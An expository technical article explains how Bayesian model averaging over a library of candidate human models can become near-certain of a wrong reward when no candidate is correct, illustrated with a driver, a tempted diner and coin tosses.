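# Bayesian model averaging for reward inference when no candidate human model is correct

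## Inferring rewards from behaviour with several candidate models of the person

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. The person's wants are represented by a reward, which assigns higher numbers to the actions and outcomes they want more. Machine-learning researchers usually call the problem inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at closely similar mathematics.

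Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour requires a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a person with a given reward. Nobody knows the correct rule for real people. One response is to use a bias library, a finite set of candidate human models, and average their conclusions, weighting each model by its probability given the behaviour, as calculated by Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging (BMA). It is well justified when one of the candidates is correct, but when none is, it can still assign nearly all the probability to a reward that the person does not have.

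### Why behaviour needs a human model

A navigation service can use the routes people take to infer how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 percent better on the project's own measure of quality. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application.

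Suppose a single driver takes the coast road home on seven evenings out of ten, although the motorway is quicker. The driver may like the sea, or may wrongly believe that the motorway is jammed on most evenings. Or the driver may prefer to be home early but keep giving in to the temptation of a bakery on the coast road. The record of trips is the same in each case, but the rewards differ.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such a record cannot by itself determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into a policy, a complete rule for acting. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy, which is enough to prove the result. The trips therefore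 fit a person who wants nothing and acts by rote as well as they fit a person who wants exactly the opposite of what the trips suggest and reliably picks the worst available action. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude these, because absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A sensible pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, with the reward reversed. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language and one can always design a language that favours a chosen answer. Still, the observer has to assume something about how people plan. The probability of the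 behaviour given a reward is undefined until someone assigns prior probabilities to the possible human models. A bias library does this by assigning some probability to each listed model and none to any other.

### Noisy rationality and the biases it leaves out

The commonest human model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common description of many kinds of human feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. In its simplest form it reads

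$$P(a\mid r,\beta)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\, r(a'))}$$

where $a$ is the action the person takes, $a'$ runs over all the actions on offer, $r(a)$ is the reward of an action, and $\beta$ sets how strongly better actions win out. Suppose two actions differ in reward by 1. A person with $\beta=0$ picks the better one half the time, a person with $\beta=1$ about 73 percent of the time, and a person with $\beta=3$ about 95 percent. As $\beta$ grows without limit the person becomes a perfect maximiser. For decisions in sequence, the long-run value of an action, including the reward that later steps will bring, takes the place of $r(a)$.

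The formula has two theoretical justifications. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for someone who is satisfied with an average reward within a set margin of the best. Economists derive the same expression by assuming that the person maximises exactly but responds to circumstances the observer cannot see, so the person's choices look random to the observer. The formula is also used in training language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this training typically assumes noisy rationality with one fixed $\beta$ for all the people judging.

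For any positive $\beta$, a noisily rational person takes the best action more often than any other, and their errors are random. Real people's errors, however, are often systematic. If a bias makes someone choose the worse of two options more than half the time, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will, given enough choices, conclude that the person prefers the worse option.

A bias library adds models of people who make specific kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a well-documented one, hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a future reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. If a delay of $d$ days multiplies value by $1/(1+d)$, then 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55. The preference reverses when both rewards are a month further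 away, because 100 dollars after 30 days is worth 3.23 and 110 dollars after 31 days is worth 3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the temptation this produces with a walker who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The walker valued the cafe more at the start, but no longer does a few steps from the doughnuts. They call this walker Naive for not foreseeing the change. A Sophisticated walker with similar preferences foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Another candidate model allows for false beliefs. Someone may walk a long way to a noodle shop without knowing it has closed, and the walk is still evidence that they like noodles. Each of these models combines a bias with some random noise in the person's choices.

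More candidate models come from altering other parts of a rational planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) models short-sightedness by changing the planner's discounting, optimism by changing its beliefs about what actions lead to, and loss aversion by distorting the reward. Some people do not yet know their reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a viewer who tries a range of film genres before settling on thrillers, and whose early choices are weak evidence of the eventual preference.

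### The joint posterior and the averaging formula

With a library in hand there are two unknowns, the reward and the human model. Write $D$ for the observed behaviour, $r$ for a candidate reward, and $M_1,\dots,M_K$ for the $K$ human models in the library. Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior, a probability for every pairing of a reward with a human model:

$$P(r,M_k\mid D)\;\propto\; P(D\mid r,M_k)\,P(r\mid M_k)\,P(M_k)$$

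On the right, $P(M_k)$ is the probability of human model $k$ before we observe any behaviour, and $P(r\mid M_k)$ is the prior probability of the reward under that model. The likelihood $P(D\mid r,M_k)$ is the probability that a person with reward $r$ who acts as $M_k$ describes would do what the real person did. The sign $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant", which here makes the probabilities add up to one. Evans and colleagues infer their agents' preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together from a posterior of this form.

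To compare human models, one averages the likelihood over the rewards that each allows. The result is the marginal likelihood:

$$P(D\mid M_k)=\sum_{r}P(D\mid r,M_k)\,P(r\mid M_k)$$

An integral replaces the sum when rewards vary continuously, and any other unknown, such as $\beta$ or the strength of discounting, needs averaging over in the same way. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives each model's posterior weight, and the weights give the BMA formula for the reward:

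$$P(M_k\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(D\mid M_j)\,P(M_j)},\qquad P(r\mid D)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(r\mid D,M_k)\,P(M_k\mid D)$$

Here $P(r\mid D,M_k)$ is what an observer would conclude about the reward if they trusted only model $k$, and $P(M_k\mid D)$ is the weight on that conclusion.

Suppose the posterior weights for the coast-road driver are 0.7 on noisy rationality and 0.3 on a temptation model. The probability that the driver would rather be home early is 5 percent under noisy rationality and 80 percent under the temptation model. Averaging over the two models gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80, or about 28 percent, whereas using only the more probable model gives 5 percent.

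The marginal likelihood depends on how widely the prior spreads, even when the spread makes no visible difference to the estimate. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a normal prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. A human model that allows a very wide range of bias strengths loses posterior probability in a similar way.

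### Why averaging looks like a sound hedge

One reason to average over models is that selecting one and treating it as true discards the evidence in all the others and usually understates the uncertainty (Steel, 2019, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*). Steel's starkest example is the effect of the death penalty on murder in the United States. Durlauf and colleagues built just 20 plausible statistical models of this effect, and their estimates of the lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. An analyst who had chosen one of the 20 in advance would not have known how much the estimate depended on that choice.

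Averaging also follows directly from the laws of probability once the human model is treated as another unknown. Suppose a human model is drawn from the library with the prior probabilities, a reward is drawn from that model's prior, and the two together generate behaviour. Over many repetitions of this process, no other estimate from the same data has a smaller average squared error than the BMA estimate. Steel cites a result of Raftery and Zheng that a BMA interval with, say, 90 percent posterior probability contains the true value at least 90 percent of the time on average. If one candidate did generate the data, then with suitable priors its posterior weight tends to one as the data accumulate.

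Steel acknowledges that these results guarantee nothing if the observations come from a distribution other than the one the game assumes, though he adds that there is no compelling argument for any particular alternative.

### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Bernardo and Smith (1994) distinguished three situations by how the true model relates to the list of candidates. In the M-closed situation, one of the candidates is true, but nobody knows which. In the M-complete situation, the true model is not on the list, but someone can conceive of it and write it down. Analysts may still prefer the listed models because they are easier to compute with or explain. In the M-open situation, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. The list is misspecified in both the M-complete and M-open situations.

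Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) acknowledge in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that authors draw the line between M-complete and M-open in different places. For Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, a problem is M-open only if no true model is conceivable, and it can be M-complete even if nobody can write the true model out. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) bases the distinction on whether the analyst has formulated a model to believe in. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) has an "M-completed" view, which replaces the true model with a reference model. Steel uses M-open for everything outside M-closed. For reward inference, the useful test is whether anyone can write down the true model. A researcher who programs a simulated person with a known bias,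 then leaves that bias out of the candidate models, has made an M-complete problem and can check the answer, which isn't possible with a real person.

Human behaviour is plausibly M-open. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most methods assume perfect optimality, noisy rationality or a close relative of it, and that real human data differ visibly from data simulated under these assumptions. They doubt that anyone will ever build a human model with no misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains. A choice between two buttons in a laboratory, for example, may come close to M-closed. But a library of five or even fifty biases would omit most of the hundreds that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, and these biases combine with one another and with forgetfulness, false beliefs and limited planning.

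Clyde and Iversen, whose argument Zulj and colleagues report, think it makes no sense to put prior probabilities on models known to be false, since such a probability expresses a belief that the model is true. Steel accepts such priors and reads them as beliefs about which models would be useful stand-ins for the truth. That reading gives the prior a meaning but doesn't change the updating, because Bayes' rule still multiplies in the likelihoods as it would if one of the candidates were correct. According to Yao and colleagues, outside the M-closed situation (in which one candidate is correct), BMA with enough data puts all its weight on the single candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence.

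### What "closest" means

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If $p(a)$ is the real frequency of action $a$ and $q(a)$ is a model's probability for it, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The natural logarithm puts the answer in nats per observation. It is zero when the model matches the real frequencies exactly and positive otherwise.

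The driver takes the coast road on 70 percent of evenings and the motorway on the other 30 percent. Candidate A gives these two actions probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and candidate B gives them 90 and 10. The KL divergence from the real behaviour is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) for A, or about 0.022 nats per evening, and 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) for B, or about 0.154. B does worse mainly because it gives the motorway too low a probability. A has the smallest divergence, which makes it the least-wrong model, and each further evening shifts the evidence towards it by an average of about 0.13 nats. This drift produces posterior collapse, the movement of nearly all the posterior weight onto one candidate.

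The calculation does not include what the driver wants. Suppose A is noisy rationality with a reward that favours the coast road, and B is a temptation model with a reward that favours getting home, whose only fault is that it makes the pull of the bakery too strong. If the driver would rather be home early, B has the right reward even though A has the smaller divergence.

### Prediction, reward and confidence

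We can judge an average over human models by whether it predicts actions well, whether it infers the right reward, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Doing well on one of these does not guarantee doing well on another.

A model can easily predict behaviour well and still get the reward wrong. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could forecast the smoking very well and still miss what the person values. In the driver example, noisy rationality with $\beta=1$ and a reward gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85, in favour of the coast road gives exactly 70 and 30 percent, so its KL divergence is zero. If the driver would rather be home early, this model has the reward backwards, and no number of further evenings on the same two roads could provide evidence against it.

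Skalse and Abate note that an inferred reward need not match a person's real intentions if it is used only to imitate them, but it must if it is used to learn what they want. Two explanations that fit the same behaviour can make different predictions when circumstances change. If the bakery on the coast road closes, a driver who went that way because the bakery tempted him moves to the motorway, while a noisily rational driver who likes the sea views stays on the coast. Stacking chooses model weights so that the weighted mixture predicts held-out data best, so the inferred reward has to be judged separately.

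Rewards that differ only by an added constant or a positive multiple rank everything in the same order, so judging whether an inferred reward is "right" also takes some care. Experiments, including those in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), often let a system pursue the inferred reward and then score its behaviour by the true reward, which the experimenter has kept hidden. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare a lenient standard, which requires only that the inferred reward pick out the same best action as the true one, with strict standards that require the whole reward to match. They study people who are still learning, assuming only that a person's average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer of such a person can meet the lenient standard, but they prove that under the strict standards no method can guarantee an average error that shrinks with more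 observations.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two uses for a full posterior over rewards: choosing behaviour that performs well despite the remaining uncertainty, and gathering more data where the uncertainty matters. Both uses fail if the posterior is overconfident, meaning that it gives its conclusions more probability than their accuracy warrants. A system that reports 99 percent certainty about each of a hundred drivers and is right about sixty is overconfident in all hundred reports, including the sixty correct ones. In the M-closed situation, with sound priors, the guarantee on BMA's intervals protects against this. Outside it, BMA offers no such protection, because the posterior weights compare the candidates only with one another and add up to one however badly they all fit.

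## A worked example: the average settles on the wrong reward

An invented example shows how posterior collapse can produce near-certainty about a reward the person does not have. A woman repeatedly chooses between a healthy meal and a tempting one. She prefers the healthy meal. She would choose it a day ahead, and she regrets choosing the tempting one. But at the counter the temptation is strong, and she picks the healthy meal only 38 percent of the time.

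A system that records her choices uses two human models. The first, noisy rationality, predicts that she picks the healthy meal 75 percent of the time if she prefers healthy food and 25 percent if she prefers tempting food. (Here $\beta$ times the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.) The second, mild temptation, adds a pull towards the tempting meal whatever she prefers. It predicts 55 percent healthy picks if she prefers healthy food and 15 percent if she prefers tempting food.

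No combination of model and reward predicts 38 percent, so the library is misspecified. It is still a fairly good library, because it contains the right kind of bias, only at too low a strength.

### The four pairs

Two human models and two possible rewards make four pairs. The KL divergence of each from the woman's real behaviour, in nats per choice, is:

| Human model | Reward | Predicted healthy picks | KL divergence |
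|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Prefers healthy | 75% | 0.305 |
| Noisy rationality | Prefers tempting | 25% | 0.041 |
| Mild temptation | Prefers healthy | 55% | 0.058 |
| Mild temptation | Prefers tempting | 15% | 0.158 |

For noisy rationality with a preference for tempting food, the calculation is 0.38 ln(0.38/0.25) + 0.62 ln(0.62/0.75), or 0.159 − 0.118. The result, 0.041 nats, is the smallest of the four, so the least-wrong pair has the wrong reward. Mild temptation with the right reward has the next smallest result, 0.017 nats higher.

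KL divergence can rank predictions differently than the gap in percentage points does. A prediction of 52 percent is 14 points from the woman's 38 percent and a prediction of 25 percent is only 13 points away, but the 52 percent prediction has the slightly smaller divergence, 0.039. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that KL divergence is not a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes its value.

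### From a small gap to near-certainty

Suppose all four pairs start equally likely, so the system begins with even odds on the woman's reward. Each choice then changes the odds between the two leading pairs. A healthy pick multiplies the odds in favour of noisy rationality with the wrong reward by 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45. A tempting pick multiplies them by 0.75/0.45, or about 1.67. She makes enough tempting picks for the increases to slightly outweigh the decreases.

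If exactly 38 of the first 100 picks are healthy, the odds reach about 5.5 to 1. The other two pairs have almost no probability left by then, so noisy rationality with the wrong reward has about 85 percent. After 300 choices, 114 of them healthy, the odds are 5.5 cubed, or about 169 to 1, and the probability is 99.4 percent. (A real sample would seldom hit 38 percent exactly, and with so small a gap the early weights would vary a lot from one sample to another.)

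The same calculation works for any two candidates. Let $p(a)$ be the real frequency of action $a$ and $q_i(a)$ its probability under pair $i$. After $n$ independent choices $a_1,\dots,a_n$, Bayes' rule gives the log odds between pairs $i$ and $j$ as

$$\ln\frac{P(i\mid D)}{P(j\mid D)}=\ln\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{q_i(a_t)}{q_j(a_t)}$$

The first term on the right is fixed by the prior. Each term in the sum has the average value

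$$\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{q_i(a)}{q_j(a)}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_j)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_i)$$

because the part of each KL divergence that depends only on $p$ cancels. On average, then, the log odds grow by $n$ times the difference in KL divergence. For the two leading pairs the difference is 0.0171, which comes to 1.71 after 100 choices, and $e^{1.71}$ is about 5.5.

Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, derives this result for two fixed models with equal priors and suggests that the factor $n$ causes the overconfidence. The difference in KL divergence is a sensible measure of which model fits better, but multiplying it by an ever larger $n$ turns any difference, however small, into near-certainty. In the M-closed situation, the same multiplication also lets BMA find the true model even when a rival is almost as good. Giordano sees no obvious way to keep that ability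 without the overconfidence.

Even if the analyst knew the woman's behaviour perfectly, the average would still settle on the wrong reward. Yao and colleagues describe a method by Li and Dunson for the M-complete situation. It weights each model in proportion to $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{KL})$, with the divergence measured from the true model or a close stand-in. With her true frequencies, this formula gives the four pairs exactly the weights above, including 99.4 percent on the wrong reward at $n=300$.

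### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence among those the prior allows. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) explains that when only one candidate is closest, the posterior converges to certainty in that candidate.

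With a finite library, the posterior concentrates on one pair if the choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every pair starts with a positive probability, and that pair has a finite KL divergence smaller than all the others. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio between that pair and any rival converges to the difference in their KL divergences, which is positive. The odds against each rival therefore grow exponentially, and since there are finitely many rivals, their combined probability goes to zero. The probability of a rival with an infinite divergence falls even faster. If the library included a perfect maximiser who prefers healthy food, the first choice of a tempting meal would reduce its probability to zero.

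Human models often have continuous parameters, such as $\beta$ or the strength of a temptation, and these require more technical conditions. Esponda and Pouzo prove a version in which the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the prior density stays above some positive number, and the predicted probabilities vary continuously with the parameters and don't differ too much from the true ones. The posterior probability of any closed set that excludes the best-fitting parameters then shrinks exponentially, at a rate given by the gap in KL divergence. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads half the time, the candidates allow only 25, 30, 60 or 90 percent, and the posterior converges to 60 percent.

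Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge when several candidates tie for closest. With continuous parameters, the arrangement of nearby candidates can break some ties. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that the posterior concentrates on a subset of the tied candidates, which it describes as the least complex and most robust. For example, a candidate on a line of equally good ones has more prior probability close to it than an isolated candidate. If two rewards tied in this way, the one the posterior favoured could depend on how the candidates were parameterized, which is unrelated to what the person wants.

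Real meals are probably not independent draws, since someone who had a burger at lunch may be more likely to have a salad at dinner. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes Berk's original restrictions as rather strong and extends the result to dependent data. He replaces the KL divergence per observation with its long-run rate, and the posterior concentrates where that rate is lowest. His result needs further assumptions about how the prior and the data fit together, and he doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence.

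The same rule holds for a much more flexible library. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that even an infinite-dimensional posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, among those the prior supports. Adding flexibility can bring the closest candidate nearer to the real behaviour, but the posterior still concentrates on the candidate that best predicts the actions.

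### What happens to the disagreement between models

BMA is supposed to show when the answer depends on the choice of model. We can measure how well it does so here by splitting the variance of the woman's inferred reward into two parts. Let $R$ equal 1 if she prefers healthy food and 0 if she prefers tempting food. Write $w_k$ for the posterior weight of human model $k$, $m_k$ for the probability of a healthy preference under that model, and $m$ for the BMA average of the $m_k$. The law of total variance gives

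$$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid D)=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,m_k(1-m_k)}_{\text{within models}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(m_k-m)^2}_{\text{between models}}$$

The within-model part is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which human model to trust. The between-model part comes from the models' disagreement about the reward. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) applies the same identity to BMA's predictions of future data and extends it to several modelling choices at once.

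For the two-model library, with 38 percent healthy picks throughout (or as near as whole meals allow), the figures are:

| Choices | Healthy picks | Probability she prefers healthy food | Within-model variance | Between-model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 49% | 0.129 | 0.121 |
| 50 | 19 | 30% | 0.002 | 0.207 |
| 100 | 38 | 15% | under 0.001 | 0.130 |
| 300 | 114 | 0.6% | under 0.001 | 0.006 |

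Both models start with even odds on the reward, so there is no between-model variance. As choices accumulate, each model puts nearly all its probability on a different reward. Under noisy rationality, her frequent tempting picks are evidence that she prefers tempting food. Under mild temptation, many of those picks are due to the temptation, and her choices overall are evidence that she prefers healthy food. After 50 choices, nearly all the remaining variance is between the models. This is a useful warning that the uncertainty about her reward comes from uncertainty about which human model to use.

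After 300 choices the warning has almost disappeared, though the models' inferences differ as much as ever. With two models, the between-model part equals $w_1w_2(m_1-m_2)^2$. The difference $m_1-m_2$ stays very close to 1 in size, since the two models assign nearly all their probability to opposite rewards. But the product $w_1w_2$ shrinks as one weight approaches one and the other approaches zero.

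A small between-model variance therefore doesn't always mean that the models agree. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) takes it to mean that the choice of model makes little difference to prediction, which is reasonable when several models have substantial weight and agree. After a collapse, the variance is small because one model has nearly all the weight, even though choosing the discarded model would reverse the conclusion about the reward.

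### Adding the missing model

Now suppose the library also includes a strong-temptation model. It predicts 38 percent healthy picks if the woman prefers healthy food and 10 percent if she prefers tempting food. The problem is now M-closed, because strong temptation combined with a healthy preference describes her behaviour exactly. The KL divergence for this combination is zero, which is 0.041 nats per choice lower than for noisy rationality with the wrong reward.

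If all six pairs start equally likely and 38 of the first 100 picks are healthy, the true pair has about 98 percent of the probability. Noisy rationality with the wrong reward, which had 85 percent without the new model, now has less than 2 percent. The updating rule and the data are the same as before, but concentrating the probability on one pair now helps because the true pair is among the candidates. *Bayesian model averaging*, a course text on statistics for nuclear physics, makes the same contrast and adds that no nuclear physics model represents reality exactly.

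Even a small prior probability on the true pair would be enough for the average to settle on the right reward. If noisy rationality with the wrong reward started out 1,000 times as probable as the true pair, the two would be equally probable after about 170 choices, and the true pair would be 99 times as probable after about 280. Leaving out the true pair amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

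Adding the true model works here partly because noisy rationality has a fixed $\beta$ and a fixed reward gap. If the library also allowed their product to equal ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, noisy rationality with a preference for tempting food would predict exactly 38 percent too. As with the driver's two roads, observing more choices could not then distinguish the two explanations, even with the true model in the library.

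### Why the least-wrong pair can have the wrong reward

Bayes' rule scores each pair of a reward and a human model by the probability it gives to the recorded actions. The reward affects that score only through the actions the pair predicts, so a wrong reward can make up for a flaw in the human model. The real woman often picks tempting food because she is strongly tempted. Noisy rationality doesn't include temptation, so it can explain her frequent tempting picks only with a reward that favors tempting food. With that reward, it fits her 62 percent rate of tempting picks better than a temptation model that has the right reward but too weak a pull.

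*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem, in which the best distribution balances giving the observed data high probability with staying close to the prior. This description remains valid when every model is wrong, but neither goal is to be right about what the person wants. Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to natural selection, with the candidates as competing variants whose fitness is proportional to their likelihood, so in the meal example they are selected for how well they predict lunch.

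Fortunati and colleagues work through a statistical case of the same kind. The data come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, but the analyst assumes that the mean is zero and estimates only the variance. The closest fit in KL divergence has variance $\sigma^2+\mu^2$. If the true mean is 3 and the true variance is 4, the estimate converges to 13 rather than 4 as more data are collected, because the squared error in the mean is added to the variance.

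A misspecified model can still give the right value for the quantity of interest. In another of their examples, the components of each observation are correlated, and the analyst wrongly treats them as independent when estimating their average power. The estimate still converges to the true power. A wrong human model can likewise lead to the right reward if its errors happen not to bias the inferred reward. KL divergence measures the size of a model's errors but not their effect on the inferred reward.

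A small change in the woman's behaviour would also change which reward the average settles on. The two leading pairs tie when she picks the healthy meal about 39.3 percent of the time. At 38 percent, the average settles on the wrong reward. If she gave in to temptation slightly less often and picked the healthy meal 40 percent of the time, it would settle on the right one, even though she wants the same thing in both cases. The tie point depends on the particular numbers someone put in the library.

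Checking the fit directly would at least reveal that something is wrong. The pair with 99.4 percent of the probability after 300 choices predicts about 75 healthy picks, with a standard deviation of 7.5. She makes 114, more than five standard deviations above the prediction. The runner-up predicts 165 and misses by almost six standard deviations. The posterior weights don't reveal these misses because they only measure how well each pair does relative to the others. The check shows that the library is inadequate, but not which reward is right. A noisy rationality model with the smaller reward gap of 0.49 would pass it with the wrong reward.

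### When the average stays safe

A library can lead to the right reward without containing the true model. Write $r^*$ for the person's real reward and $q_{k,r}$ for the action probabilities under human model $k$ with reward $r$. Under the conditions of Berk's theorem for a finite library, the average settles on $r^*$ when

$$\min_k \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{k,r^*})\;<\;\min_{k,\;r\neq r^*}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{k,r})$$

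In words, the best pair with the correct reward must predict the actions better than the best pair with any wrong reward. This condition fails narrowly in the original meal example, with 0.058 on the left side and 0.041 on the right.

The average would have settled on the right reward if the added temptation model had been only slightly wrong. Suppose the model predicted 42 percent healthy picks for a woman who prefers healthy food, instead of the true 38. The library would still be misspecified, but that pair's divergence would be only 0.003, and after 100 choices the average would give the right reward a probability of about 98 percent. Any prediction between 25 and about 52 percent would eventually have led to the right reward. The original two-model library also works for some people it does not describe correctly. A friend with the same reward but weaker temptation might pick the healthy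 meal half the time. Mild temptation with a healthy preference is clearly the closest pair for her, and after 100 choices, half of them healthy, the probability of the wrong reward is about one in a million.

Collapse does no harm when every candidate with a serious chance of ending up with nearly all the posterior weight has the right reward. But a system can observe only whether its candidates agree, not whether they are right. If a library contained only versions of noisy rationality, each with a different positive $\beta$, they would all infer that the woman prefers tempting food, because every version treats the more frequent pick as the preferred one. The between-model variance would be small from the beginning, but this would not be evidence that the inferred reward is right.

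With few data, the average is also fairly safe, in the weaker sense that it remains uncertain. After 10 choices, 4 of them healthy, the system still gives the right reward a probability of 49 percent. The number of choices needed to reach given odds is roughly the logarithm of those odds divided by the difference in KL divergence. With a difference of 0.0171 and exactly 38 percent healthy choices, the system takes about 172 choices to become 95 percent certain of the wrong reward and about 269 to become 99 percent certain. For the driver with the coast road, where the difference was 0.13, reaching 99 percent takes only about 35 evenings.

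This protection disappears as the records grow. Jewson notes that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a misspecified model. If a meal service recorded three of the woman's choices a day, the posterior probability of the wrong reward would reach 95 percent in about eight weeks.

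## Near-certainty that changes with the sample: evolutionary trees, an economy and brain scans

The calculations for the woman at the lunch counter assumed that exactly 38 percent of her recorded picks were healthy. In real records, the share would vary by chance around 38 percent. When two wrong candidate models fit almost equally well, this variation can determine which one gets nearly all the probability. Two systems that observed the same woman in different months could then each be almost certain of her reward but disagree about what it is.

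### A fair coin and two biased models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, isolate this effect with a fair coin. One model gives heads a probability of 40 percent and the other 60 percent, and the two start out equally likely. They are wrong by the same amount, about 0.020 nats per toss. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent model by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After $n$ tosses with $x$ heads, the log odds are

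$$\ln\frac{P(60\%\mid D)}{P(40\%\mid D)}=(2x-n)\,\ln 1.5$$

Every toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk. Their mean stays at zero, but their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses the standard deviation is 12.8, and a distance of 4.6 is enough to give one model a probability above 99 percent. A result of 506 heads and 494 tails exceeds that distance.

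Yang and Zhu calculate that 72.8 percent of data sets of 1,000 tosses give one of the two models a posterior probability above 99 percent. The share rises to 91 percent with 10,000 tosses and 99 percent with a million. These near-certain results are split evenly between the two models, although there is no reason to prefer either.

Exact ties are rare in practice, so Yang and Zhu also compare a 42 percent model with the 60 percent one. The 42 percent model is less wrong, so its posterior probability must eventually approach 1. Yet after 1,000 tosses, 14.8 percent of data sets give the worse model a posterior probability above 99 percent. That share stays above 1 percent for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens when the two models err in opposite directions. If the candidates are 40 and 42 percent,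 which both err towards tails, the better one wins without these reversals.

As in the meal example, $n$ independent observations shift the log odds between any two fixed candidates by $n\Delta$ on average, where $\Delta$ is the difference in KL divergence. The standard deviation of this shift is $s\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio for one observation. The mean grows faster, but the standard deviation is larger until $n$ reaches $(s/\Delta)^2$, which is large when $\Delta$ is small compared with $s$. Until then, chance strongly affects which candidate wins.

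### The same woman in different samples

In the meal example, the two leading pairs were noisy rationality with the wrong reward, which predicts 25 percent healthy picks, and mild temptation with the right reward, which predicts 55 percent. When 38 percent of picks are healthy, $\Delta$ is 0.0171 and $s$ is 0.631, so $(s/\Delta)^2$ is about 1,360 choices.

At 300 choices, the log odds therefore have a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 10.9. By the normal approximation, the system assigns more than 99 percent probability to the wrong reward in roughly 52 percent of samples and to the right reward in another 19 percent. In the remaining 29 percent, neither reward's probability exceeds 99 percent.

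Changing eight of the 300 lunches can reverse the conclusion. If 114 of the picks are healthy, the probability that she prefers healthy food is 0.6 percent. With 118 it is 52 percent, and with 122 it is 99.5 percent. The number of healthy picks has a standard deviation of 8.4, so it often differs by eight or more between samples.

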